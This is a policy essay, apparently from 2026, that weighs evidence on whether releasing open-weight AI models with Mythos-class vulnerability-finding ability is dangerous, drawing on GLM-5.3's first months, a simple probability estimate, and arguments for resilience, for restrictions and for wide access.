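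This is a fair revision, but the original claim still has a problem. Lambert used GLM-5.3's uneventful first month as evidence of what would have happened if Mythos had been released with open weights in April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had been using Mythos for nearly five months. Fasano and colleagues say that Glasswing members had used this head start to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. With an open-weight release in April, attackers would have got Mythos at the same time as defenders. A quiet autumn could therefore mean either that open-weight Mythos would have been harmless or that the delay prevented harm.

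Some evidence supports Lambert's view. By November, maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. If the world avoided disaster with most of those flaws still open, something other than a shortage of flaws was probably limiting attackers. But that count leaves out the repairs Glasswing members made to their own products, and nobody knows how much worse September would have been without those repairs.

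### How much 14 weeks can show

A simple calculation gives an idea of how far the absence of a disaster should change anyone's mind. Suppose that a freely available Mythos-class model leads to large, visible disasters at random times, at an average rate of μ a year. Fourteen weeks is about 0.27 years, so the chance of seeing none is

exp(−0.27μ).

If μ were 12, or one disaster a month, the chance of an autumn without disasters would be about 4%, so anyone who expected that many was almost certainly wrong. If μ were two, the chance would be 58%, so such an autumn would be unsurprising. Someone who had thought two disasters a year and none equally likely should now put the probability of two a year at about 37%.

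Even that may be too large a change, because criminals need time to learn to use a new model, and victims may not discover a break-in for months. If attackers needed eight weeks to prepare, only six weeks of the record would count, and the figure would be 44%.

Attackers' gains are also hard to measure separately from defenders' gains. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 on real software and found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). It rated 1,097 of them medium to high in severity, and some were about 40 years old. Attackers can no longer use the flaws that were repaired as a result. The autumn's record shows at best the difference between attackers' and defenders' gains, which could be small even if both gains were large.

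Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. With several strong open-weight models available, and closed models improving as well, researchers will find it even harder to tell which model contributed to an attack.

### The case for resilience first

Before GLM-5.3 existed, Wilson and Uren had concluded that governments could no longer confine AI hacking skills to people with good intentions. In the podcast episode *Open weight models make the Mythos debate moot*, they drew this conclusion from a warning by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They also discussed Operation Endgame, an international police campaign against cybercriminals, which has been very successful but has to continue because the gangs keep recovering.

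Kapoor and Narayanan give the fullest argument in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Like Toner, they expect controls to become increasingly intrusive, and mention licences for models and limits on what researchers may publish. They cite encryption as a warning from history. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released some. It later gave up most of these controls, and online banking now depends on encryption. They add that a defence based on nonproliferation can collapse if a single breakthrough makes training cheap.

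GLM-5.3 fits this argument well, since Z.ai got from GLM-5.2 to roughly Mythos Preview's level through post-training alone. What happened in October is also encouraging in some ways, because patches, temporary closures and emergency responders helped regardless of which model the attackers were using.

The best reply is that October also showed how poor resilience still is. PHP's maintainers had known about a dangerous bug for two years, and a fix for Brotli had been public for nearly eight months without being released. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, and admit that the early internet went through a period when teenagers could bring down major websites. If hardening is that slow, even a five-month delay is useful.

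Their position would look weaker if governments and companies spent far more on hardening over the next few years and losses still jumped after each open-weight release, or if well-defended organisations were hit about as often as poorly defended ones.

### The case for limiting open models

People who want limits on open models attribute the quiet autumn mostly to luck. Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, and nobody can withdraw the model if they are right. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) summarises Anthropic's July proposals. The company supports open models where the risks are limited, but wants mandatory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, tighter controls on chip exports, and action against large-scale copying of closed models.

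The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers the security concerns credible but doubts that restrictions would stop sophisticated attackers. It also thinks restrictions could favour large AI companies, and points to lawyers and others who need open models to work with confidential data. Lawfare cites an Axios source close to the Trump administration, who said that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. The companies' commercial interest does not rule out a real danger, but it is a good reason to seek independent evidence.

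A more serious objection is that GLM-5.3 is Chinese. An American law would not have prevented Z.ai from publishing it, and attackers can download it anywhere. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that fear of open models is ceding ground to China. Restrictions that applied only to American developers would cede more ground without taking anything away from attackers. Anthropic's proposals on chips and copying are meant to address this by slowing foreign developers, but GLM-5.3 was released when chip controls were already in force.

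This camp's claim that models as capable as Mythos Preview are too dangerous to publish would be hard to defend if several such models circulated freely for two years, investigators got much better at identifying them, and losses from cyberattacks stayed close to their earlier trend. One very damaging attack that investigators could trace to GLM-5.3 would strengthen the claim and discredit Lambert's assessment of "fine".

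### The case for wide access

Z.ai, Saxe and Lambert all think that open models help defenders. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai launched its code-scanning service, OpenVuln, together with GLM-5.3. Lambert now thinks open models provide some balance between attack and defence. On this view, October was unpleasant because defenders were finally finding flaws that had been there for years, and it would be a mistake to keep the tools from small teams that need them.

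PHP2Shell partly supports those who want to publish stronger models, since the flaws were more than a decade old and AI helped researchers show how dangerous they were. But the researchers used closed models, so the case supports giving defenders good AI without showing whether the weights have to be public. Z.ai's figure of 2,436 counts flaws found, not repaired, and these flaws add to the maintainers' backlog. Saxe's own warning about criminals running agents in private is another problem for those who want to publish stronger models.

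The most useful measure to watch is how quickly defenders repair flaws compared with how quickly attackers exploit them. If open models help small teams, those teams' repair times should fall over the next year. If attackers get faster and repair times don't change, wide access will have helped attackers more than defenders.
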